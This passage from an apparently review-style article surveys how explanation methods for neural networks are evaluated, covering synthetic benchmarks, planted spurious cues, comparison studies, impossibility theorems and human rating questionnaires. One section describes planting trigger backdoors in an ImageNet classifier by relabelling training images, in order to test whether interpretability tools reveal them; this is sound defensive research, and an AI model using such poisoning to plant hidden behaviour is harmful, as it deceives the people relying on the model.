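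In tests of 24 combinations of method and network, every method was weak at ranking the parts by importance, although many found the important areas. Integrated Gradients did best on average among the methods that work on any network. The order of the methods changed from one network to another, and scores were consistently higher for VGG16 than for ResNet-50. Grad-CAM and RISE tended to miss relevant parts, perhaps because the parts are small and these two methods produce coarse maps.

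The framework can also assess explanations that are not heatmaps. The network ProtoPNet, for example, explains its output by matching patches of the input picture to patches from training pictures. Of 1,000 such patches, only 510 shared a bird part with their match, and 26.3% of the patches contained no part of the bird.

Removing one part at a time has the same limitation as deleting one word from the film review, since two parts that each identify the species would both appear unimportant. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their scores treat each part as if it acted alone, but argue that this is reasonable because an attribution also gives each part a separate number. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) similarly derives importance from how the predictions change when parts do. It criticises earlier image benchmarks for testing where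 the attribution lies rather than how large it is.

### Planted cues that nobody suspects

Researchers can also plant a fault in a network and check whether the explanation reveals it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer checking a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. The engineer doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the image.

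The researchers trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a cue to the training images of one class. The cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check that a network had learned the cue, the researchers added it to images that the network had placed in other classes. They called the network flawed if more than 85% of these images moved to the cue's class, and sound if, for every cue and class, fewer than 10% moved.

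They then used SSIM to compare the saliency maps with a map that marks only the cue. When the images contained the tag, the flawed network's maps highlighted it. On hand X-rays, the similarity was between 0.65 and 0.67 for the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, and 0.81 for guided backpropagation. But the maps often highlighted the tag for the sound network as well, so an engineer who saw the tag highlighted could not conclude that the network relied on it. On the dog photographs, the gradient's map matched the tag slightly better for the sound network (0.76) than for the flawed one (0.71). None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blur.

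If the engineer has only images without the tag, a heatmap cannot highlight it. Adebayo and colleagues measured how much the flawed and sound networks' maps differed on such images, and concluded that the maps did not reveal the tag. The similarity is hard to interpret, because two sound networks might also have different maps and the engineer has only one network. In the study of wolves and huskies, by contrast, the students could see the snow in the photographs.

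Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model, and only some knew that the classifier might rely on a spurious cue. Besides SmoothGrad, the study included TCAV, which measures how much an output depends on a user-defined concept, and influence functions, which find the training images that most affected an output. The table gives the median answers.

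| Explanation | Flawed, no warning | Flawed, warning | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the flawed classifier. Without the warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV still helped somewhat, lowering the median rating for the flawed classifier from 4 to 3 while leaving the sound one at 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and an engineer who is unsure might still release the classifier. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) concludes more optimistically that some explanations may be able to reveal unknown cues.

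### Planted triggers

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 triggers in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. Each trigger made the network give a particular wrong answer. Four were small pictures that could be pasted into any image, such as a smiley face that made the network answer "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. Four were visual styles, such as a texture of jellybeans. The last four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which made the network answer "cicada" 30.8% of the time. To plant a trigger, they relabelled about one training image in 3,000, or one in 1,500 for ordinary objects.

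Casper and colleagues first tested 16 attribution methods on 100 images containing pasted triggers, and measured the correlation between each attribution map and the trigger's location. They used an edge detector as a control. Only occlusion consistently beat it on both networks, though the gradient, LIME and a few others did slightly better than it on average. Occlusion works by covering up patches of the image, which is well suited to finding a compact pasted picture. The researchers warn that it struggles with very small features, very large ones and combinations of features.

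Unlike attribution methods, feature synthesis methods can help a user find a trigger without already having an image that contains it. They construct an image or a patch that pushes the network towards a chosen output, and a person looks for a recognisable pattern in it. To test nine of these methods, Casper and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. One group saw the images from all nine methods, and each of the others saw those from one method. For each trigger, people tried to pick it from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time.

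Even the best methods led people to the right trigger less than half the time, and no method worked for the visual styles. The most successful methods adjusted an image generator to produce patches that fool the network, or searched for natural photographs with a similar effect. Showing people the results of all nine methods worked best overall, though not by a statistically significant margin.

Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis achieves more than attribution with less information. That seems a fair description of the information each kind of method needs, but the two experiments don't compare success rates directly. The attribution experiment measured correlation with the trigger's location, for pasted triggers only, while the synthesis experiment counted people's answers for all three kinds of trigger. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability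 Competition* that entries to a later competition using the same benchmark set a new record, but that helping people to diagnose triggers reliably remains difficult.

### Does the model use the intended cue?

All of these tests except the direct measurements in FunnyBirds assume that the model uses the evidence the experimenter had in mind, which high accuracy does not prove. In one of Yang and Kim's experiments, every picture of a bamboo forest contained a dog and no picture of any other scene did. The network classified 97% of the bamboo forests correctly, and still classified 78% correctly when the dog was removed, so it did not need the dog for most of these pictures. A test that required every heatmap to mark only the dog would have penalised accurate heatmaps.

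One way to test whether a network uses a cue is to change the cue and see whether the output changes, as Yang and Kim did by removing objects and Adebayo and colleagues did by adding tags. This is much better evidence than accuracy, but it shows only that the cue has an effect, and other parts of the image may affect the output too. Even if adding a tag can move an X-ray into the class of young children, the network may still use the bones as well when a tagged X-ray does show a young child's hand. Adebayo and colleagues count only the tag as the right answer, so their test would score a map that showed both the tag and the bones as partly wrong.

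The second reply is to design data in which no other cue works. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* places circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The backgrounds do not predict the shape, so the paper treats any attribution to them as an error. This is reasonable if the network has learned the task well, but a network can respond to something that carries no information. FunnyBirds checks for this by removing background objects and measuring how the score changes.

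Even in a well-designed test, the network may use cues outside the known answer. Arras and colleagues concede that their network could answer questions about shape from an object's shadow, which is not part of the known answer. They therefore looked separately at questions about colour, which is visible only on the object itself. The scores hardly changed (LRP's went from 0.85 to 0.87), and they concluded that the network relies mainly on the target object. This check is partly circular because it depends on the maps that the test is supposed to evaluate. Rendering the scenes without shadows and asking the same questions would be more direct.

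A third reply is to build the model by hand instead of training it. *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs each of its artificial tables with a handcrafted model that is perfectly accurate. It argues that known answers derived from data can be trusted only with such a model, because many different models can fit the same data equally well. *BEAM* (Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues, 2027; presented in August 2026) does the same for images by constructing convolutional networks and vision transformers in which each pixel's exact contribution is known.

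Common attribution methods made several kinds of error on the *BEAM* models. Their accuracy differed between pixels that count for a class and those that count against it. They highlighted every instance of a concept when only some affected the output, and they misrepresented non-linear relationships. They also failed to show when the model had chosen a class because a feature was absent. The model's use of another cue cannot explain these errors.

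Correlated features make the problem worse in trained models, because a model can use one feature in place of another. Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) tested five methods on XAI-Bench, a set of artificial tables with known answers, and found that correlation between features affected the quality of explanations more than the choice of method did. When correlation was high, MAPLE did better than the methods based on Shapley values.

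### From planted cues to natural ones

The more control experimenters have over a model, the less it resembles the ones people use. A method that explains a handcrafted network correctly may fail on a trained one with millions of parameters. Yang and Kim accept that a method that works on their pictures may not work on real photographs. But they argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones, which would make tests with known answers useful mainly for ruling methods out.

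The argument works only if the artificial test is easier for the method. Small objects and an unusual network can make an artificial test harder than one on ordinary photographs. Grad-CAM was the worst method on CLEVR-XAI and among the best on the pasted objects, so failing one artificial test does not even predict failing another. The errors found by *BEAM* may be better grounds for ruling methods out, since they concern basic operations that trained networks also perform.

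Planted triggers are probably easier to find than natural faults in one respect, because a network tends to learn a very strong association between the trigger and the output. Casper and colleagues make this point, but also say it is unclear how strongly failure on their benchmark counts against a method. Hesse and colleagues tried more realistic backgrounds and textures for their birds and found the results hardly changed, which is some evidence that the lack of realism matters little. They still recommend testing methods on natural images too.

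Natural cues can also differ in kind from planted ones. Most of the planted cues are compact objects with clear outlines, which a heatmap can mark. Adebayo and colleagues cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on which scanner had taken the X-ray. The scanner may affect the whole image, as the blur and the visual styles did. The methods had the most trouble revealing those planted cues.

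## Large comparisons and why their rankings conflict

Most comparisons of explanation methods cover a handful of methods and a few tests, and the people who run them have often developed one of the methods. Several groups have run much larger comparisons. One of the largest, LATEC (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024, *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*), applied 20 tests to 17 methods. Eleven tests measure faithfulness, six measure stability and three measure complexity. The data are images, three-dimensional medical scans and point clouds (sets of points that trace the surface of an object), with three datasets and three networks for each. Some methods don't work on every network or kind of data, which leaves 7,560 combinations of method, test, dataset and network.

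### Whether the tests agree on a method's rank

Each faithfulness test in LATEC ranks all the methods, so every method gets eleven ranks. If the tests measured the same thing, one method's ranks would lie close together. If the tests had nothing in common, the ranks would be scattered as if drawn at random. For $n$ methods, random ranks have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{n^2-1}{12}}$$

or about 4.9 when $n$ is 17. Klein and colleagues used Levene's test, a standard way of comparing variances, to check whether a method's ranks varied significantly less than random ones. They used a 10% threshold, so about one comparison in ten would pass by luck.

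On images, this check covered nine combinations of dataset and network. The 14 attribution methods passed 44% of the time on average. Expected Gradients (also called GradientSHAP), which averages Integrated Gradients over many replacement values drawn from the data, passed in all nine combinations, while occlusion passed in none. Over all the image data, occlusion ranked second of 17 methods on faithfulness correlation but 16th on pixel flipping, a version of the deletion test. Two papers that each used only one of these tests would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether to recommend occlusion.

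The table shows ten of the methods. DeepLIFT SHAP is based on DeepLIFT, which compares the network's output for the actual input with its output for a reference input and traces the difference back through the network. DeepLIFT SHAP averages the results over several reference inputs.

| Method | Faithfulness tests agree (of 9) | Average rank, faithfulness | Average rank, stability | Average rank, complexity |
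|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 6 | 4.8 | 7.7 | 7.0 |
| Expected Gradients | 9 | 5.9 | 4.2 | 17.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2 | 7.6 | 8.0 | 4.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 5 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 9.3 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| Gradient | 6 | 10.7 | 5.5 | 12.3 |
| LRP | 2 | 12.5 | 11.2 | 1.0 |
| Kernel SHAP | 7 | 14.3 | 14.5 | 14.3 |
| LIME | 5 | 14.7 | 14.5 | 6.7 |

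DeepLIFT SHAP ranked first on faithfulness and LRP ranked first on complexity, where simpler explanations rank higher. Expected Gradients ranked first on stability but last on complexity. The tests gave Kernel SHAP similar ranks because most of them put it near the bottom, so agreement between tests does not by itself show that a method is good.

Klein and colleagues distrust the complexity ranking, even though the three complexity tests agreed about every method. The tests share a flaw that would make them agree even if the ranking were wrong. They treat each pixel separately, so they favour a method that marks a few scattered pixels over one that marks a single compact region. Grad-CAM therefore counts as complex, although its maps look less noisy than most.

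A similar problem affects the stability ranking. Three of the six stability tests compare the change in the explanation with the change in the input, the output or the network's internal activity, and they rank the methods almost identically. Expected Gradients came first on all three. It came ninth on the local Lipschitz estimate and seventh on max-sensitivity, while Integrated Gradients came first on both. If the three similar tests were counted as one, Expected Gradients would still lead, with an average rank of 5.75, but guided backpropagation would replace the gradient in second place. These differences between tests may help explain why GradientSHAP was less stable than Integrated Gradients in the FASS benchmark, which used different measures.

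Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients as a starting point because, they say, it consistently ranks among the top methods for faithfulness and stability. Their results support this for images and, a little less clearly, for medical scans. On point clouds, however, Expected Gradients ranked eighth of 14 methods on stability and joint eighth on faithfulness. LIME was the least faithful method on images but the most faithful on point clouds. One likely reason is that LIME's results on images depend heavily on how it divides each image into patches.

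### Whether a ranking carries over to other data

Klein and colleagues found that rankings mostly carried over between datasets and networks for the same kind of data. Gevaert and colleagues used eight image datasets in the 2024 version of their study and reached the opposite conclusion. They compared DeepLIFT with DeepLIFT SHAP, which takes much longer to compute. On ImageNet, DeepLIFT SHAP scored better for 60% to 80% of the images on most tests. The two methods scored about the same on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, DeepLIFT scored better for most images on almost every test.

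The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Gevaert and colleagues used images ranging from 28 by 28 to 224 by 224 pixels, and they saw fewer differences among the three collections of large photographs than among the rest. Klein and colleagues limit their claim to datasets with similar dimensions and characteristics. A ranking from ImageNet may therefore apply fairly well to other large photographs but poorly to small pictures of digits.

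Even within one dataset, the best method varied from image to image. Gevaert and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement between rankings, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

A value of 1 means that a test ranks the methods identically for every image, and 0 means that the rankings are no more consistent than chance. Most tests had low values, so a handful of example images can give a misleading impression of which method is better.

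Results of the parameter randomisation test also depended on the data. XRAI, which adds up attributions within regions of an image, passed on MNIST, the only dataset its developers had used for this test, but failed on others. Gevaert and colleagues recommend that practitioners run their own comparison on the data and network they intend to use. They suggest discarding methods that fail the randomisation test, comparing the rest with a random control, and then comparing the best few with each other to see whether a method that needs more computation performs well enough to justify it.

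### Different meanings of agreement

Gevaert and colleagues extended *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett and colleagues, 2020), which measured how well the scores from different tests correlate. They summarise the earlier study as finding that scores depended heavily on details such as the replacement value and the order of removal, which suggested that tests meant to measure accuracy were measuring different properties. In their larger study, Gevaert and colleagues also found low correlations between most tests.

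On ImageNet, however, versions of the same test with different replacement values correlated fairly well, at 0.54 to 0.92. Gevaert and colleagues calculated these correlations for one method at a time, checking whether two tests gave high scores to the same images. Some images lose their predicted class easily whatever replaces the pixels, so two tests can give high scores to the same images and still rank the methods differently. This partly explains why the correlations seem to contradict the finding that the replacement value can reorder the methods.

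In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues compared the methods' average scores instead, which is closer to what someone choosing a method needs to know. The correlation between two versions of pixel flipping with different replacement values sometimes fell below 0.2. Selectivity, a test that removes whole patches, was much steadier, with correlations above 0.85. No two faithfulness tests correlated significantly on all the networks and datasets the researchers tried.

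*M4* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) compares five tests on nine image networks and five text networks. One test trains a network on images in which small added patches determine the label, then checks whether the explanation marks those patches. Another averages a method's explanations of the same image over several networks, treats the average as the correct answer, and measures how close each network's explanation comes to it. In the table of results for ResNet-50, the first column of scores gives the average fall in output when the most relevant pixels are removed first, and the second gives the gap between this removal order and the reverse.

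| Explanation | Fall in output (high is good) | Gap between orders (high is good) | Closeness to average (high is good) | Infidelity (low is good) | Planted patch (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.599 | 0.008 | – | 3.015 | 0.078 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.628 | 0.424 | 0.835 | 2.496 | 1.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.709 | 0.377 | 0.812 | 2.373 | 0.999 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.701 | 0.369 | 0.820 | 2.323 | 0.998 |

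Each of the three real methods came first on at least one test. The planted patch was so easy to find that it hardly distinguished the methods. Results also varied between similar networks. Integrated Gradients did well on ResNets with 101 and 152 layers but not on the one with 50. On transformers, the best method was usually Bidirectional Explanations, which several of the same researchers had developed.

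Closeness to the average correlated moderately with the gap between removal orders (0.58) and with infidelity (−0.59, which also indicates agreement because lower infidelity is better). But closeness to the average is a doubtful measure of faithfulness. An edge detector would get a perfect score because it gives the same map for every network. And if two networks rely on different parts of an image, a method that correctly shows the difference gets a lower score.

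### Worthless explanations among the real ones

Random attributions scored 0.599 on the first test in the table, almost as high as Grad-CAM's 0.628. Removing random patches of 16 by 16 pixels scored nearly as high, so the damage doesn't come only from removing scattered pixels. Taking the difference between the two removal orders cancels most of the damage that any removal causes, and on that measure the random control scored almost zero.

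Stassin and colleagues checked for this problem more systematically by scoring nine real methods alongside three worthless explanations: random noise, the output of an edge detector, and the same bright spot in the centre of every image. They scored the explanations on 2,000 ImageNet images with two networks and on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with one.

None of the six faithfulness tests ranked all three worthless explanations low on every network and dataset. Pixel flipping and selectivity ranked random noise highly on ResNet-50. Another test, which measures how steadily the output rises as features are restored in order of increasing importance, ranked the central spot best on one dataset and worst on another. On VGG-16, the faithfulness tests barely distinguished between the methods.

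These results are more troubling than disagreement about which real method is best. Two tests can rank Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients differently because they check different claims, but a fixed spot in the centre involves no claim about the network. It could still do well on a test for an ordinary reason, as it did in the pointing game. Comparing a method with several simple controls would at least show how much of its score can be achieved without any information about the network.

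A newer comparison shows a similar conflict for object detectors, networks that find and label every object in a picture. *ODExAI* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Cao, 2025) compared three methods on two detectors and two datasets. D-CLOSE, which masks regions at several scales, had the largest difference between insertion and deletion areas in all four cases. G-CAME, which uses gradients, did best on the pointing game, a test that favours its design because it concentrates its map around the detected object. On one detector, the difference between areas was 0.863 for D-CLOSE and 0.549 for G-CAME. But G-CAME hit the object 96% of the time, compared with 88% for D-CLOSE, and took half a second instead of 71 seconds.

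### How practitioners deal with disagreement

People who use these methods rarely see such comparisons. They see two explanations of one output. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists about what they count as a disagreement and turned the answers into scores. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ features that explanations $A$ and $B$ have in common:

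$$\frac{|\text{top}_k(A) \cap \text{top}_k(B)|}{k}$$

Suppose one method lists the main reasons for a refused loan as income, debt and age, in that order, and another lists debt, income and missed payments. They share two of their three features, so their feature agreement is 2/3. A stricter score that counts a shared feature only if both methods give it the same rank is zero, because income and debt are in opposite order.

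Krishna and colleagues compared six common methods on tables, text and images, and found that the methods often disagreed. Many of the data scientists they questioned resolved such disagreements with informal rules, such as choosing a method they already favoured. Larger comparisons published since then offer more evidence, but readers still have to choose which test to trust.

### Two theoretical limits

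Better tests would not remove all of these conflicts, because an attribution leaves out most of what a model does. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a strong version of this claim for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the actual input and its average output for the reference inputs. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties, as does Expected Gradients, one of the leading methods in LATEC.

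The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output would change if one feature moved within some range around its current value. It has two main conditions:

1. At least some of the reference values for that feature lie outside the range. A black image usually satisfies this, as does almost any set of training data.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour in question inside the range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this for piecewise linear behaviour.

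Now suppose the user has to decide between two possible behaviours, such as rising and falling, from the attribution alone. Specificity is the probability of a correct answer when the first behaviour is true, and sensitivity is the probability when the second is true, each for the worst model in the class. Whatever rule the user follows,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. The attribution therefore cannot guarantee anything better than guessing.

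Two models with a single feature show why. Let $A(x) = x$ and $B(x) = \min(3x,\, 2-x)$, with 0 as the reference value and 1 as the actual value. Both models output 0 at the reference value and 1 at the actual value, so a complete method must give the feature an attribution of 1 in both. Raising the feature to 1.1 raises the output of $A$ to 1.1 but lowers the output of $B$ to 0.9. A loan applicant who saw only the attribution could not tell whether a higher income would help. An attribution of zero is no more informative, because a model's output can rise, fall back to its starting value, and still be changing steeply at the applicant's position. The proof constructs such a pair of models for any two behaviours the user might want to distinguish.

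This is a worst-case result, and real training might never produce the models on which the methods fail. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether five explanation methods could be used to predict if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing on both questions. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data. On images, all five were close to guessing. The theorem doesn't apply to the gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME, so it can't fully explain the image results.

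The practical advice is to specify the question and test it directly on the model, by changing the feature many times and recording the output. For small enough changes, the gradient is reliable. Despite the theorem, Integrated Gradients is still useful for a different question, which is how the actual input differs from the reference input.

Han and colleagues (2022) reached a related result in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* They showed that several popular methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion and the gradient, fit a simple model to the network over some neighbourhood of the input. The methods differ in which neighbourhood they use and how they measure the error of the fit. If the network is more complicated than the simple model, no single fit is best in every neighbourhood. Han and colleagues call this a "no free lunch" theorem, after similar results about learning algorithms.

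In the earlier example of the model $B$, a line with slope −1 describes the model perfectly near $x = 1$, but it predicts 2 at $x = 0$, where the true output is 0. A line with slope 1 is exact at both 0 and 1, but it predicts 1.1 at $x = 1.1$, where the true output is 0.9. The first line resembles the gradient's explanation, and the second that of Integrated Gradients. Neither line is wrong in its own neighbourhood, but no straight line fits both neighbourhoods. Tests that alter the input, such as infidelity, involve the same choice of neighbourhood.

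### Training an explainer on the tests

Against this background, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, make a surprising claim: one explanation can be the best possible on ten faithfulness tests at once. They use this idea to train a neural network that produces attributions directly, in four steps:

1. Explain each training input with many existing methods, 14 of them for images, and discard near-duplicates.
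2. Score the remaining explanations on all ten tests and keep only those that pass a threshold on every one.
3. Train the new network to imitate the explanations that remain.
4. Gradually switch to a second objective, which rewards a high faithfulness correlation.

The finished explainer takes about 3 milliseconds to explain an ImageNet photograph, compared with 95 for Integrated Gradients and 121 for LIME on the same network.

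Guo and colleagues assume that there is an attribution that, for every possible collection of feature groups, achieves the highest possible correlation between the groups' summed attributions and the effects of removing them. They prove that this attribution would be optimal on four tests that use attribution values, and that its ranking would be optimal on six tests that use only the order. They do not prove that such an attribution exists for a given model.

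The proof implies that if removing one group of features changes the output more than removing another, the first group's attributions must have the larger sum. Often no set of attributions can meet this requirement for every pair of groups. In the film review model, removing "truly" changes the score more than removing "wonderful", so "truly" needs the higher attribution. But removing "superb" and "wonderful" together changes it more than removing "superb" and "truly", so "wonderful" needs the higher attribution. Attributions that meet the requirement exist if each feature raises the output by a fixed amount regardless of the others, but people rarely use neural networks for problems that simple.

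Opposite rankings of existing methods do not by themselves refute the theory, because ten tests could disagree about imperfect explanations and still share the same best one, as Guo and colleagues suppose. But the film review shows that the best explanations can differ too. The theory also treats the tests as more alike than they are in practice. It measures every effect in the same way and replaces the squared error in infidelity with a correlation, so methods are no longer penalized for attributions of the wrong size.

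DeepFaith had or tied for the best average rank in all 12 experiments on images, text and tables. Its average ranks ranged from 1.8 to 4.4, where a method that came first on every test would average 1. On one text dataset, plain occlusion tied with it for both networks. The published version, *Learning for Highly Faithful Explainability* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2026), repeats the claim that one mapping is optimal on all ten tests. Its abstract also describes the objective as free from assumptions about the model, and the explainer as better than all earlier methods on all the tests. The 2025 results do not support either statement, because the theory assumes that the optimal attribution exists and the average ranks are above 1.

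A method can also rank well but score poorly. For one ImageNet network, DeepFaith's faithfulness correlation was 0.026, so its attributions were almost uncorrelated with the effect of removing random groups of patches. Training on the theoretical objective alone gave −0.047. It also did worse than training on imitation alone on most image and text tests, and Guo and colleagues report that it failed to converge. Much of DeepFaith's success therefore seems to come from imitating explanations that already scored well.

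The comparison favours DeepFaith because the same ten tests were used to select its training examples and to score its results. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Wang and Wang (2024) showing that an optimiser can find orders for removing parts of the input that change the prediction as much as possible without reflecting how the model behaves. Optimising for a test can still improve explanations when the test matches a real question, as it did when Yeh and colleagues helped people work out whether a network used the picture or the caption. DeepFaith's scores alone are not enough to tell whether its explanations improved or it only learned to score well. Once trained, the explainer works from the input alone, without using the model, so a useful check would be to plant a cue that none of the 14 original methods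 can find and see whether DeepFaith marks it.

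## How people rate explanations

A method can do well on every formal test and still produce explanations that people dismiss, so many researchers treat human approval as a separate criterion. Dembinsky and colleagues include plausibility in their framework because people more easily accept and interpret explanations that match what they already know. Researchers measure approval either by comparing an explanation with evidence that people have marked or by asking people what they think of it.

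### Overlap with marked evidence

For explanations that select passages of text, DeYoung and colleagues measure the overlap with the passages that people marked in ERASER. If $A$ is a selected passage and $B$ a marked one, the overlap is the number of words they share divided by the number of words in either:

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

An overlap above 0.5 counts as a match. Requiring identical passages would be too strict, since one extra word rarely changes the meaning.

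For attributions, DeYoung and colleagues take the top-ranked words at every possible cut-off and calculate precision, the share of selected words that people marked, and recall, the share of marked words that the method selected. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, and higher is better. The table gives this score for five of the seven datasets.

| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
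|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.417 | 0.385 | 0.280 | 0.259 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.244 | 0.224 | 0.208 | 0.186 |
| Common-sense questions | 0.606 | 0.585 | 0.544 | 0.594 |
| Fact checking | 0.235 | 0.232 | 0.291 | 0.244 |
| Logical relations between sentences | 0.395 | 0.416 | 0.513 | 0.357 |

LIME had the best comprehensiveness on all five datasets, meaning that removing its top-ranked words lowered the model's confidence the most. But on three of the datasets, attention was a better match than LIME for the words people had marked, and on the common-sense questions LIME was a worse match than random words.

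Attention had a much larger lead on the other two datasets, which contain very long documents, but this is probably an artefact. On reports of clinical trials it scored 0.506, compared with 0.014 for random words. A method that gave every word the same value would score almost the same as attention. Its precision-recall curve would have only two points: a conventional starting point with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0, and the selection of every word, with a precision of about 0.014 and a recall of 1. The area under a straight line between them is $(1 + 0.014)/2 = 0.507$. Removing the words that attention ranked highest also affected the model no more than removing random ones.

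*EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on film reviews, using a different language model. SHAP matched people's marks best, while DeepLIFT did best overall on faithfulness.

An explanation's overlap with the passages people mark cannot test its faithfulness, because people mark what the model should have used, as Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) extends the objection to every test that compares explanations with prior knowledge. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) found that the marked passages do not necessarily score well on sufficiency and comprehensiveness, so an explanation could match them perfectly and still fail those tests. People also disagree about what to mark. In ERASER, their agreement ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is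 chance.

### Questionnaires

In *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues developed a widely used questionnaire on satisfaction. They define satisfaction as the degree to which users "feel that they understand" the system. People rate how much they agree with eight statements, including that the explanation has sufficient detail, seems complete and is useful to their goals. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) still used it, alongside a separate questionnaire on trust.

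Trust questionnaires measure people's opinion of the system more than of the explanation, so a high score is a good result only if the system is trustworthy. The questionnaire in *Features of Explainability* (2022), for example, includes "I am confident in the app" and "I am wary of the app", with the second scored in reverse.

To check their questionnaire, Hoffman and colleagues had eight volunteers rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology, such as how cruise control works. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00. The difference was large but, with so few people, not statistically significant. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors. A false explanation that is detailed and well written would be a harder test.

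People can feel that they understand a system without understanding it. Hoffman and colleagues assume that satisfying explanations help people form an accurate picture of a system, which helps them use it well. If they are right, researchers could use people's satisfaction as a proxy for how well they perform with the system.

### Explanations that carry no information

A placebic explanation sounds like a reason but adds nothing to what the listener already knows. The idea comes from a 1978 study by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, who found that people would accept uninformative excuses for small inconveniences.

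In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), about 100 people practised chess puzzles with a computer that recommended moves, then solved more puzzles alone. One group received no explanations, another received placebic ones, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third received actionable ones, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn".

The test score rewarded few moves and fast solutions. The group given actionable explanations averaged 0.129, the group given placebic explanations 0.102, and the group given no explanations 0.110. Only the difference between the actionable and placebic groups was significant. The groups did not differ significantly in how they rated their satisfaction or the explanations' power. Shymanski and colleagues discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts as unfinished, too slow or too full of mistakes, which makes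 the performance result less reliable.

Their larger study, *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), had 189 participants decide at what age imaginary people should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. A placebic explanation would be that filing at 70 brings the most benefits in the long run. An actionable one would be that this person will live a long time, so they should file later to get higher monthly payments.

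In the test, the average error was 2.52 years for the actionable group, 3.05 for the placebic group and 2.87 for the group without explanations. The actionable group did significantly better than the placebic group. Its errors were not quite significantly smaller than those of the group without explanations, but its bonus payments, which depended on accuracy, were significantly higher.

Satisfaction with the computer assistant was equivalent in the two groups that received explanations, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. The study showed neither a difference nor equivalence in the other two ratings, satisfaction with the practice session and the explanations' perceived power, though both tended to be higher for the actionable explanations. The one clear result is weaker than it looks, because only one of the three statements used to measure satisfaction with the assistant was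 about its explanations, and the other two were about enjoying the assistant.

People who made smaller errors rated the explanations as more powerful. Shymanski and colleagues take this to mean that ratings depend on how well people did, regardless of the quality of the explanation. But people who learned more from the explanations may have rated them higher for that reason. Participants had also seen their errors and bonuses before filling in the questionnaire.

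Neither study tested an explanation method or used explanations of a neural network. The pension system was a calculator that works out the best filing ages from facts such as income and lifespan. In both studies, the researchers wrote the explanations, and the actionable ones mostly taught people about pensions or chess. The results are therefore evidence about questionnaires, but little evidence of how often methods for neural networks produce empty explanations.

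Heatmaps may be harder to fake than sentences. Shymanski and colleagues cite an earlier study by Nourani and colleagues, in which people thought an image classifier was less accurate when its explanations went against their expectations. A placebic sentence, which gives no real information, does not conflict with anything the reader expects.

### Whether formal scores predict ratings

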